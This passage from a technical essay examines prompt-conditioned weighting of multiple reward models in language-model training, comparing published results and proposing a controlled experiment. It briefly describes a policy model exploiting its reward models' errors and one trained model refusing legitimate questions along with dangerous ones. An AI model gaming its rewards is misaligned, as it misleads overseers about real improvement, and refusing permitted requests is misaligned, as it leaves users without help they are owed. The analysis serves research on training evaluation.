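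The levels can be made comparable by subtracting the score of a reference response to the same prompt, so that any shift cancels. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues do this for a different purpose, using a stock refusal as the reference for harmlessness and an estimate of the 85th percentile of the unaligned model's scores for helpfulness. Applied to the Orchestrator, this would fix the problem in the shifted example, but the targets would then measure how far a response scores above the reference on each objective, not how much each objective matters.

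### What comparisons reveal

ArmoRM's gate doesn't have the problem with shifts because Wang and colleagues train it on preferred and rejected responses together. Adding 0.3 to both safety scores leaves their difference, and therefore the loss, unchanged. ArmoRM also learns its scores from absolute ratings, so the level of each score is meaningful.

Comparisons have a different weakness, which is that many of them contain little information about the weights. Take two objectives, with a weight of $w$ on safety and $1-w$ on helpfulness. Let $d_h$ and $d_s$ be the differences in helpfulness and safety between the two responses, $c$ the scaling factor in the gate's loss, and $p$ the predicted probability of the recorded choice. By the standard formula for logistic regression, the information that one comparison provides about $w$ is

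$$I(w) = c^2\,(d_s-d_h)^2\,p\,(1-p)$$

If one response is better by the same amount on both objectives, the comparison provides no information about the weights, because every weighting predicts the same choice. Suppose $c = 10$ and the current weights are equal. The tablet pair, where the objectives conflict, provides 12.1 units of information. A pair in which the preferred response is 0.3 better on helpfulness and 0.1 better on safety provides 0.42. To estimate the weight with a standard error of 0.05, a developer would need about 33 comparisons like the first or 950 like the second, all on prompts that share the same right weights.

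Pairs on which the objectives agree can also push the gate toward the wrong weights. Shifting weight to the objective with the larger difference lowers the loss on that pair even if the labeller cared only about the other objective. *MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) leaves out pairs on which all the attributes agree when it builds training data from attribute ratings.

Correlated rewards cause a similar problem. In HelpSteer2, correctness and helpfulness ratings have a correlation of 0.943. If the two ratings have equal spread, the variance of their difference is about 6 per cent of what it would be without the correlation, so a developer needs roughly 17 times as many comparisons to learn how to divide weight between them as it would if they were uncorrelated. A bad division does little harm at first because it barely changes how responses are ranked. But if the model starts giving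 answers that sound helpful but are wrong as training proceeds, the two scores will diverge, and errors in the division will have a larger effect on the rankings.

A learned weight also reflects how reliable a score is. Li and colleagues use their theorem about uninformative safety rules to argue for giving such rules little weight, which is sensible for predicting choices. But a gate may then give safety a low weight on a topic because the safety scorer is nearly random there, even if people care most about safety. The developer would need a better scorer but could not tell this from the weight alone.

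The reward vector may even omit what mattered to people when they chose between responses. *PersonaFeedback* (2025), a benchmark of personalised responses, used a reward model to score each response on HelpSteer2's five attributes, and people's choices had little correlation with any of them. A gate trained on such choices would still output weights, based on whatever weak associations it found.

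Asking people for their reasons avoids some of these problems. Annotators for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) wrote a short justification for each choice, and a keyword search found correctness in 49.4 per cent of them, coherence in 49.5 per cent and verbosity in 31.2 per cent. The share mentioning coherence ranged from 39.1 to 56.5 per cent across kinds of prompt. This is direct evidence that the stated reasons vary with the prompt, though keyword counts are a crude measure of importance. Annotators for the earlier *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) wrote more than twice as much and mentioned every attribute more often.

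Annotators' stated reasons may also omit some of their real ones. A language-model analysis of the earlier dataset found stylistic factors in only 5.9 per cent of justifications, although previous work had found that such factors influence people substantially. The annotators had instructions to concentrate on substance.

### When the prompt doesn't settle the question

Two people can send the same words and want different things. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, give the example of a medical question, where the better answer may depend on whether the user is a doctor. They treat the prompt as a partial description of what the user intends, and divide the error of a reward model into two parts. Let $\Delta_z$ be the true difference in value between two responses in context $z$, $p(z\mid x)$ the probability of that context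 given the prompt, and hats the model's estimates. Then

$$|\Delta-\hat\Delta| \;\le\; \sum_z p(z\mid x)\,|\Delta_z-\hat\Delta_z| \;+\; \sum_z |\hat\Delta_z|\,|p(z\mid x)-\hat p(z\mid x)|$$

The first sum is the error in judging responses once the context is known. The second is the error from misjudging the context, and most of a gate's mistakes would be of this kind.

Suppose the careful tablet answer is worth 0.4 more than the bare number to an ordinary user and 0.2 less to a pharmacist. If 80 per cent of the people who ask are ordinary users, its average advantage is 0.28. A model with the correct values for both groups would estimate 0.10 if it weighted them equally, and the error of 0.18 would come entirely from the wrong proportions. A gate with the exact proportions would still give the pharmacist the wrong weights, because both groups send the same prompt.

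Pitis and colleagues tested the two parts with pairs of responses whose ranking reverses when the context changes. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the data, and people agreed with at least 95 per cent of the labels in a small check. Without the context, models could do no better than chance. GPT-4 Turbo chose correctly 90 per cent of the time when the context was a sentence stating which features mattered, and 75 per cent when the context described the user's situation and the model had to work out what mattered. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on similar data scored 98 and 96 per cent with the same two kinds of context, so training can close most of this gap, at least on synthetic examples.

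Inferring the context from real prompts helped much less. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 guess a context for each of 1,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the responses of two models. With these contexts, their trained model's accuracy rose only from 77.2 to 78.1 per cent. It rose to 90.9 per cent when GPT-4 had also seen which response the person chose, although a context written that way can reveal the choice. The right context would probably help a good deal, but the prompt and the two responses were not enough to identify it.

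Models can also fail to follow the context they are given. One 13-billion-parameter reward model, when instructed to give random ratings, still agreed with 72 per cent of the original choices on Chatbot Arena, although random ratings should produce 50 per cent agreement.

A person's earlier choices are more informative. For five invented users, accuracy was 53 per cent without a profile, 64 per cent with a profile inferred from two choices, 76 per cent with one inferred from 32 choices, and 80 per cent with the true profile. These results support per-user weights more than per-prompt weights.

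Shen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *MiCRo*. They train several reward functions at once on ordinary comparisons, with a small router that weights them according to the prompt, and say that meaningful weights are hard to assign without a clear signal of what the user wants. They therefore retrain the router on examples that state the user's criteria, 50 for each attribute. The router's targets multiply each function's previous weight by

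$$\big[P_k(y^+ \text{ preferred to } y^-)\big]^{1/\tau}$$

and then rescale the weights to sum to one. Here $P_k$ is the probability that reward function $k$ gave to the actual choice. This is another softmax, but one that rewards a function for predicting the choice. On the tablet pair, with equal starting weights and $\tau = 1$, safety gets 0.60, and adding 0.3 to both safety scores changes nothing.

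On the test set of Pitis and colleagues, the retrained router reached 82.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 78.4 per cent for several reward functions with fixed weights and 65.9 per cent for a single function. Most of the improvement over a single function came from using several. Because the input also included the context, the comparison shows that a router can follow stated criteria but does not show whether it can guess unstated ones.

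### When people disagree

Labellers who see the same pair often disagree. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found disputed choices in 39 per cent of the pairs in one dataset and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2, excluding cases where everyone was nearly indifferent. They examined samples by hand and attributed more than three quarters of the disputes to causes such as length, complexity or an underspecified request, and only a minority to errors. Refusals on safety grounds contributed to 16 per cent of disputes in the first dataset, so labellers disagree on some of the prompts for which developers want a gate.

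A prompt-conditioned gate can't represent such a dispute. If half the labellers choose each tablet answer, the weights that best fit their choices put one third on safety, which makes the two answers tie. Half the labellers might put nearly all the weight on safety and the other half almost none, and the gate would still learn a weight that none of them holds. Taking a majority vote before training hides the disagreement, because it turns a narrow split into a clear preference. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models favoured one response about as strongly on disputed pairs as on agreed ones, even when trained on every individual label.

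Their alternative predicts a distribution of rewards for each response. It scored 0.16 higher at telling disputed pairs from agreed ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A developer could use it to find the prompts for which preference data has no single answer, then set the weights for those prompts as a matter of policy.

### What wrong weights do

The harm from a wrong weight depends on whether the weight is too high or too low. On the tablet question, setting the safety weight too high does no harm, but if the gate misclassifies the question as a pharmacology exercise, training rewards an answer that gives only the number.

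The wording of some prompts hides their risk. A request may look like fiction or schoolwork, or be dangerous only in light of something said earlier. During training, the developer chooses the prompts, so the main danger is that the model learns to be less cautious with any request that looks like these. In the steerable version of the Orchestrator, the adapter also runs when people use the model, so users who don't set the weights themselves can still change them by rewording a request, deliberately or not.

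The gate is also weak on unfamiliar topics, where its weights can look just as confident as they do on topics in its training data. Fixed weights may suit a new topic badly too, but they won't shift to an extreme.

The model can also exploit the errors of whichever reward the gate favours. If two rewards make independent errors of the same typical size, weighting them equally reduces the error in the total to 71 per cent of that size, while weights of 0.95 and 0.05 reduce it only to 95 per cent. Fixed weights that favour one reward have the same drawback, but the Orchestrator's low temperature produces lopsided weights on many prompts. The favoured reward may also be the one whose level happens to be too high.

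### Limiting the damage

Setting a minimum weight is the simplest protection. A safety weight of at least 0.35 would guarantee the careful tablet answer whatever the gate outputs. But it would also stop the gate from correcting the answer to the poison exercise, which needs a safety weight below 0.3. The developer has to choose between these mistakes, and losing a worked solution does less harm than encouraging an overdose. A lower minimum for schoolwork would keep both answers, if the system can recognise schoolwork.

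Smoothing the weights makes extreme errors less likely. At a temperature of 1, the shift in this section's first example would raise the safety weight from 0.45 to 0.52, instead of from 0.12 to 0.73. But smoothing also shrinks real differences between prompts, and the poison exercise would get a safety weight of 0.35, which is too high. Shen and colleagues instead add a penalty that pulls the router towards uniform weights during the first stage of training. Mixing the gate's output with the best constant weights has a similar effect.

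Learning weights for coarse categories takes much less data, because ten categories and ten objectives require 90 free weights, compared with about 41,000 parameters for the simple linear gate. *HelpSteer* (2023) fits a regression of overall helpfulness on four other attributes, which gives average weights for a whole dataset, and a developer could fit a separate regression for each category. Collecting comparisons in which the objectives conflict would help, since about 33 of them were enough in the earlier example.

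Pitis and colleagues found some evidence that categories are useful. They wrote one context for each subset of two benchmarks, and their model's accuracy rose from 88.7 to 91.9 per cent on one benchmark and from 83.8 to 87.1 per cent on the other. However, they knew which subset each prompt belonged to, and a deployed system would have to infer this.

To reduce exploitation, a developer can fit the weights to trusted scores. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) describes a method for doing this with constant weights. The method samples several responses to each of a few prompts, scores them with a trusted measure such as a check against a reference solution, and adjusts the weights to raise that score. A penalty on large weights limits overfitting.

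Wang, Nagpal and colleagues instead replace each reward with $\log\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$, where $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the score of the reference response, so an objective counts for less once it is well above its reference. Suppose one response would beat the reference 99 per cent of the time and another 99.9 per cent. With raw rewards and a KL coefficient of 1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the second over the first by 10. With the transformed rewards, it multiplies them by only 1.01, so raising an already high score gains much less. When they trained a small PaLM 2 model to be helpful and harmless, the transformed sum did better than the raw sum at every strength of the KL penalty they tried, as judged by a model that played no part in training. The transformation changes the emphasis on each objective from prompt to prompt without a gate, although the reference scores have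 to suit each prompt.

Whatever the method, a developer can audit the weights before training on them. One useful test is whether the weights rank the preferred response first on held-out pairs more often than the best constant weights do. The Orchestrator's own target would fail this test on the cleaning question. A developer can also test the weights by rewording prompts to see whether they change, comparing the safety weights with people's independent judgements of risk, and adding a constant to one reward and retraining. Before interpreting the weights, a developer should add together those of rewards that nearly duplicate each other, such as correctness and helpfulness. Shen and colleagues also recommend auditing the reward functions and masking any that give unusually high scores to the rejected responses in safety datasets.

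## What the direct comparisons show

Liu and colleagues report a large gain from prompt-conditioned weights. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO on the UltraFeedback dataset, using four rewards (instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness). One run used the Preference Orchestrator's weights for each prompt, and another weighted the four rewards equally. GPT-4o judged the answers on three benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure how often it prefers the model's answer to one from an older OpenAI model, and on MT-Bench it scores the answers out of ten. The table also includes three methods that don't combine several rewards, including WPO, which trains directly on preference pairs.

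| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, adjusted for style | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.03 | 34.08 | 48.5 | 44.3 | 7.71 |
| PPO, one overall reward | 39.52 | 39.79 | 55.3 | 48.9 | 7.81 |
| WPO | 44.11 | 40.06 | 62.0 | 53.0 | 7.81 |
| PPO, four rewards, uniform weights | 41.38 | 44.83 | 44.2 | 34.1 | 7.20 |
| PPO, four rewards, adapter's weights | 47.30 | 50.35 | 63.5 | 54.2 | 7.93 |

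The adapter leads uniform weights by 5.9 points on AlpacaEval 2, 19.3 on Arena-Hard and 0.73 on MT-Bench. But the model trained with uniform weights does worse than plain supervised fine-tuning on Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, and it trails PPO with a single reward by 11 points on Arena-Hard. A developer would probably check the uniform-weights run for a fault before concluding that every prompt needs its own weights.

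The uniform run does well on length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2, though, beating every method in the paper except the adapter. Short answers don't explain its poor result on Arena-Hard, because adjusting for style, including length, lowers its score by another ten points.

With these four objectives, a 19-point difference is even harder to explain by better trade-offs. Answers that are truthful and follow instructions are usually helpful too, so the rewards probably rank answers similarly much of the time. When they do, shifting weight between them changes little.

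At least three other explanations are possible. The first is that one reward dominated the uniform sum because the rewards were on different scales. Liu and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each objective and do not describe rescaling the scores in this experiment.

The second is the effective strength of the KL penalty. If the four rewards have the same spread and pairwise correlations of 0.5, their average has 79 per cent of the spread of a single reward. This has the same effect as making the penalty about a quarter stronger. The adapter's low temperature often puts most of the weight on one reward, which avoids this shrinkage. The model trained with the adapter could therefore have moved further from the reference model at the same $\beta$.

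Finally, the adapter may have favoured the same one or two rewards on nearly every prompt, which constant weights could also do. Liu and colleagues don't report the adapter's average weights.

The adapter's model also beats WPO by 3.2 points on AlpacaEval 2, or 10.3 points adjusted for length. Its lead on Arena-Hard is 1.5 points, which is less than the standard error of about two points for a win rate on 500 prompts. WPO differs from the adapter in much more than its weights, so these results don't isolate the effect of the weights. Liu and colleagues report no results for tuned constant weights or for models larger than 7 billion parameters, and no repeated training runs or human judgements.

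The paper also plots reward during training and describes the faster growth of the adapter's reward as evidence of its efficiency. The baseline is PPO on a single reward model, so the plot compares two different quantities. The adapter's reward also has a built-in advantage when the adapter puts the most weight on the highest score. Suppose an answer scores 0.9 on one objective and 0.5 on another. Its combined reward is 0.70 with equal weights and 0.89 with the Orchestrator's softmax.

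### Gains measured by the training rewards

The steerable version of the Orchestrator also beats Rewards-in-Context in summarisation and dialogue, but this comparison used equal weights on every test prompt. Higher is better for every score in the table.

| Task | Objectives | Rewards-in-Context | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Preference / faithfulness | 1.35 / −0.21 | 1.46 / −0.19 |
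| Summaries | Preference / faithfulness / second preference model | 0.84 / −0.25 / 1.69 | 0.95 / −0.23 / 2.12 |
| Assistant | Harmlessness / helpfulness | 0.34 / 2.00 | 0.57 / 2.10 |
| Assistant | Harmlessness / helpfulness / humour | 0.03 / 1.31 / 0.65 | 0.47 / 1.28 / 1.03 |

These results suggest that the Orchestrator chooses useful training examples, but the prompt format may also have affected them, because the Orchestrator adds weights to the prompt while Rewards-in-Context adds target scores. Running the Orchestrator's procedure with random weights would separate the adapter's contribution from the effect of the format.

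The comparison with fixed-weight reinforcement learning is less informative. On both tasks, the fixed-weight method's scores for the first two objectives are identical whether there are two objectives or three. Equal weights would be one half each with two objectives and one third each with three, so separately trained models should have different scores. Liu and colleagues may have used one trained model for both cases.

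The reward models that guided training also produced these scores, so a method can raise its scores by exploiting the reward models' mistakes. *Which Preferences to Train On?* tested for this by rescoring existing answers with reward models not used in training. Rewards-in-Context had done well under the original reward models, but its scores fell sharply under the new ones, while the paper's own method stayed ahead. Both methods use weights that a user supplies, so the comparison does not test inferring weights from prompts. It does show that scores from the training reward models are poor evidence of real improvement. The Orchestrator's steerable version, which builds on the same approach as Rewards-in-Context, should be tested the same way.

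### Gates inside reward models

Wang and colleagues compare ArmoRM with the Bradley-Terry reward model that supplied its frozen network. On RewardBench, ArmoRM scores 89.0 and the original model 83.6. The difference varies a great deal by category:

| Category | Original reward model | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 99.4 | 96.9 |
| Difficult chat | 65.1 | 76.8 |
| Safety | 87.8 | 92.2 |
| Reasoning | 86.4 | 97.3 |
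| Older preference datasets | 74.9 | 74.3 |

Most of the gain comes from difficult chat and reasoning, not from the safety prompts that Wang and colleagues use to motivate the gate. ArmoRM also adds 19 scores learned from detailed ratings, a correction for verbosity and training on ten preference datasets, any of which could have contributed to the gain. The June 2024 preprint includes no test of the same 19 scores with constant weights, which would have isolated the gate's effect.

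Other researchers have made comparisons closer to this one. In ENCORE's safety experiments, a gate scored only half a point higher than uniform weights. In MiCRo, a retrained router beat fixed weights by 3.8 points, but its input included a statement of what the user wanted. These results suggest that a gate helps more when the input states the relevant criteria.

Wen and colleagues don't test constant weights either, but one of their comparisons comes close. They built three reward models for questions about images, all from the same labels, which include the weights that GPT-4o assigned:

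- The sequential model first predicts helpfulness and harmlessness. A small network then turns those two numbers into a reward without seeing the query. It therefore applies one fixed rule to every query, though not necessarily a weighted sum.
- The parallel model predicts the reward directly from the query, picture and answer, while also learning to predict the two separate scores.
- The single-output model uses the same input but predicts only the reward.

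Wen and colleagues used each reward model to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO. The win rates in the table are for the trained model against the original, so 50 means no change. Accuracy is measured on pairs of answers whose labelled scores differ by at least 2.

| Measure | Sequential | Parallel | Single output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the weighted score | 85.5 | 96.3 | 79.1 |
| Helpfulness win rate, BeaverTails-V | 51.44 | 62.65 | 13.94 |
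| Harmlessness win rate, BeaverTails-V | 52.63 | 67.91 | 29.08 |
| Harmlessness win rate, SPA-VL | 48.30 | 87.92 | 29.08 |
| Safe answers on SIUO | 39.16 | 63.47 | 41.91 |
| Successful attacks on MM-SafetyBench (lower is better) | 48.45 | 31.66 | 37.30 |

Advocates of prompt-conditioned rewards would predict the parallel model's lead over the sequential one. But the single-output model also receives the query and did much worse than the fixed rule on BeaverTails-V, so access to the query is not enough by itself. Training with the single-output model produced a language model that gave stock refusals to both dangerous and legitimate questions.

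The parallel model also predicts harmlessness more accurately than the sequential one (92.6 per cent compared with 87.9), so the weighting explains only part of its advantage. The accuracy test favours the parallel model because the test labels use GPT-4o's weights for each query, which a fixed rule can't reproduce. GPT-4o also judged the final answers. A better control would keep the parallel design but replace GPT-4o's weights with one tuned pair of weights for all queries.

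The starting models may also have differed. The parallel results come from the full method, which first trains the model to recognise danger in pictures. That stage alone raises the share of safe answers from 38.78 to 48.79 per cent on SIUO, a benchmark of text and images that are harmless separately but risky together. The sequential run ended at 39.16 per cent, so it either skipped the stage or lost the gain during reinforcement learning. Even without the stage, GRPO with the parallel reward reaches 59.88 per cent, well above the sequential run.

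Wen and colleagues also compared their method with Safe-RLHF-V, which uses a constraint on harm. They gave it their own reward models and tried four settings of the constraint, which makes it a better-tuned baseline than the Orchestrator's uniform weights. The full method scores 7.6 points higher than Safe-RLHF-V on SIUO safety and 26 points higher on SPA-VL harmlessness. Without the earlier training stage, GRPO scores only 4.0 points higher on SIUO safety and 8.5 points lower on SPA-VL harmlessness. It still has much higher helpfulness win rates than Safe-RLHF-V, so neither method is better on every measure.

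### Experiments that change mainly the weights

*RUBAS* (2026) reports a much closer test of prompt-specific weights. The method trains agents to behave safely, using several rubric dimensions as rewards. In one version, a judge model writes the weights for each task along with the rubric's criteria, while the other version uses one hand-chosen set of weights for every task.

Fixed weights did slightly better overall than prompt-conditioned weights. They matched or improved safety on all three models tested, by 0.1 to 3.0 percentage points, and changed usefulness by −1.0 to 0.8 points. *RUBAS* therefore uses fixed weights in its main experiments.

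This is evidence against using a judge model to generate weights when the tasks are similar. It is weaker evidence about a gate trained on human choices, or about a dataset that mixes dangerous requests with calculus exercises.

*Rubrics as Rewards* trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 3,500 examples from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics, and tested it on another 1,000. Here too, including the rubrics' weights during training hardly changed the score. Training with a broader range of criteria worked better than training with only the essential checks, so the choice of criteria mattered more than their weights.

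*ARES* (2026) compares rubrics written for each question with one general rubric that covers qualities such as accuracy, completeness and clarity. Both versions use the same training data and GRPO set-up. The question-specific rubrics scored higher on average across benchmarks, but the general rubric did better on HealthBench and WritingBench. Because the criteria and the weights both changed, the higher average doesn't show whether varying the weights helped.

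*MetaRubric* (2026) updates the descriptions and weights in its rubrics during training, and tests the effect of freezing one or both. Freezing both lowered the score of a model from the Qwen3-4B family by 3.17 points on difficult HealthBench questions and by 4.40 points on questions about dental X-rays. Freezing the descriptions did more harm than freezing the weights on the HealthBench questions, but the reverse was true on the X-ray questions, which suggests that weights can matter on some tasks. However, each prompt keeps its own rubric even when the rubric is frozen, so the experiment measures the value of updating weights, not of conditioning them on the prompt. The same limitation applies to the 2.8-point gain that Shen and colleagues got by adjusting written weights.

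In some settings, the choice of fixed weights hardly affects performance. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) rewards a model for satisfying both a supplied rubric and one it writes itself. Weighting the two rewards 5 to 3, equally or 3 to 5 changed performance by no more than 1.3 per cent, so setting the weights for each prompt within that range would probably help little.

A test with images gives a similar result. *CARINOX* (Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues, 2025) improves generated images by using four reward models to adjust the random noise from which the generator starts. It compares equal weights with separate weights for each of eight categories of prompt, such as colour, texture and the number of objects. In each category, a reward's weight was proportional to how closely its scores had matched human ratings. The scores below are averages over the eight categories.

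| Image generator | Original | Equal weights | Category weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD-Turbo | 0.387 | 0.554 | 0.560 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.554 |
| PixArt-α DMD | 0.355 | 0.556 | 0.558 |

Optimising the noise helped a great deal, but varying the weights by category made almost no difference. Misclassified prompts can't explain the weights' small effect, because the benchmark supplied the correct categories. Differences in gradient size between rewards probably didn't cancel the weights either, because the method shortens large gradients to the same maximum length before applying the weights, and the average gradient from every reward was well above that maximum.

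The weights varied only modestly, however. On complex prompts, one reward's correlation with human ratings was about 2.4 times another's, and the new weights changed the score by at most 0.003. On prompts about the number of objects, all four correlations were almost equal, yet SD-Turbo's score rose by 0.013. That rise is probably ordinary variation, and it is larger than the change in any of the three averages. (These correlations are Kendall's, while the weights use Spearman's, which usually gives a similar pattern.)

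Kasaei and colleagues did not fine-tune the generators, and their weights reflect how reliable each scorer is rather than how much each quality matters to the user, so a language model might still gain from prompt-conditioned weights. However, their result does show that correct categories and sensible weights can produce almost no improvement.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

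A decisive experiment would train one language model on the same prompts and rewards with six ways of setting the weights:

1. Uniform weights would connect the results to published comparisons.
2. Tuned constants would show how well fixed weights can do. The developer could fit them to the adapter's preference data and then adjust them in a few trial runs.
3. The adapter's mean weights, applied to every prompt, would preserve its overall priorities without matching weights to prompts.
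4. Shuffled weights would give each prompt the weights that the adapter chose for another prompt. The developer should shuffle once and keep the assignment, because reshuffling throughout training would tend to average the weights out.
5. A category table would use the adapter's mean weights within each of about ten categories.
6. The adapter itself would supply separate weights for each prompt.

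Before training, the developer should convert the rewards to a common scale in the same way for all six versions. The weights should always sum to one. The tuned constants and the adapter should get the same number of trial runs, because the adapter also has settings to tune, such as its temperature.

The small-error approximation for the alignment gap predicts how these versions should compare. Suppose there are two objectives, with a right safety weight $w^*$ for each prompt and an adapter that outputs $\hat w$. If $v$, the variance of the difference between the two scores, is the same on every prompt, then

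$$\text{Gap}_{\text{shuffled}} - \text{Gap}_{\text{adapter}} \approx \frac{v}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat w, w^*)$$

$$\text{Gap}_{\text{mean}} - \text{Gap}_{\text{adapter}} \approx \frac{v}{2\beta}\,\big[2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat w, w^*) - \mathrm{Var}(\hat w)\big]$$

The adapter does better than a shuffled version of its weights whenever its output tends to rise with the right weight. To do better than a fixed weight equal to its mean output, its output also must not vary too much.

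This comparison assumes that the two categories in the table are those from the earlier example, where half the prompts need a safety weight of 0.1 and half need 0.8. A moderate adapter gives them 0.3 and 0.9 respectively. An extreme adapter outputs only 0.05 or 0.95, and picks the one nearer the right weight 60 per cent of the time. The table gives the average squared error in the safety weight, which is proportional to the gap in this approximation.

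| Weights used in training | Moderate adapter | Extreme adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Tuned constants | 0.123 | 0.123 |
| Adapter's mean | 0.145 | 0.125 |
| Adapter's weights, shuffled | 0.235 | 0.328 |
| Adapter's mean in each category | 0.025 | 0.070 |
| Adapter | 0.025 | 0.265 |

The moderate adapter is much better than any constant weights, although a simple category table does just as well. The extreme adapter beats its shuffled weights but has more than twice the error of uniform weights. Averaging its output within each category removes most of the noise and makes it useful. The Orchestrator's low temperature makes the extreme case a realistic concern.

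Each comparison in the experiment would answer a different question:

| Comparison | What a win for the first would show |
|---|---|
| Tuned constants and uniform weights | Uniform weights are a weak baseline |
| Adapter's mean and uniform weights | The adapter found a better overall balance |
| Adapter and shuffled weights | Matching weights to prompts helps |
| Adapter and its mean | The benefit of matching exceeds the harm from errors |
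| Category table and tuned constants | Broad categories are enough to improve on constants |
| Adapter and category table | Differences within categories also matter |
| Adapter and tuned constants | The adapter beats the practical alternative |

Lopsided weights can weaken the effective KL penalty and make some prompts count more than others during training. Averaging the adapter's weights removes much of that effect, so a win over the averaged version alone could be misleading. The shuffled version is also useful because it preserves the distribution of the weights, though it can still change which prompts have the most influence. The developer should also measure each model's KL divergence from the reference model and compare the versions at similar KL values.

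People should judge complete answers without knowing which version produced them. If the true preference rate is 55 per cent, about 800 independent comparisons give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the preference. The comparisons should cover several training runs of each version, because even hundreds of judgements on one pair of models can't show whether another run would give the same result. The developer should also report results by category and score the answers with reward models not used in training. If a language model helped choose the weights, a different one should do any automated judging.

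Five runs of each version would mean 30 training runs. Wen and colleagues' reinforcement-learning stage took about 560 GPU hours, so 30 runs of that size would take about 16,800. Ten trial runs each for the constants and the adapter would add about 11,200.

A developer could start with a much smaller experiment. Wang and colleagues have released ArmoRM, so anyone can keep its 19 scores frozen and compare the six sets of weights on held-out human choices. This would supply the fixed-weight comparison missing from the preprint, though it wouldn't show how a language model behaves after training. If the gate can't beat tuned constants here, there would be little reason to run the full experiment.

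The prompts also have to include cases that need different weights. The developer can check this beforehand by fitting constants separately to human choices in each prompt category. If the fitted weights barely differ, the adapter and the tuned constants should perform about equally, and that result would be weak evidence about datasets with more varied prompts.
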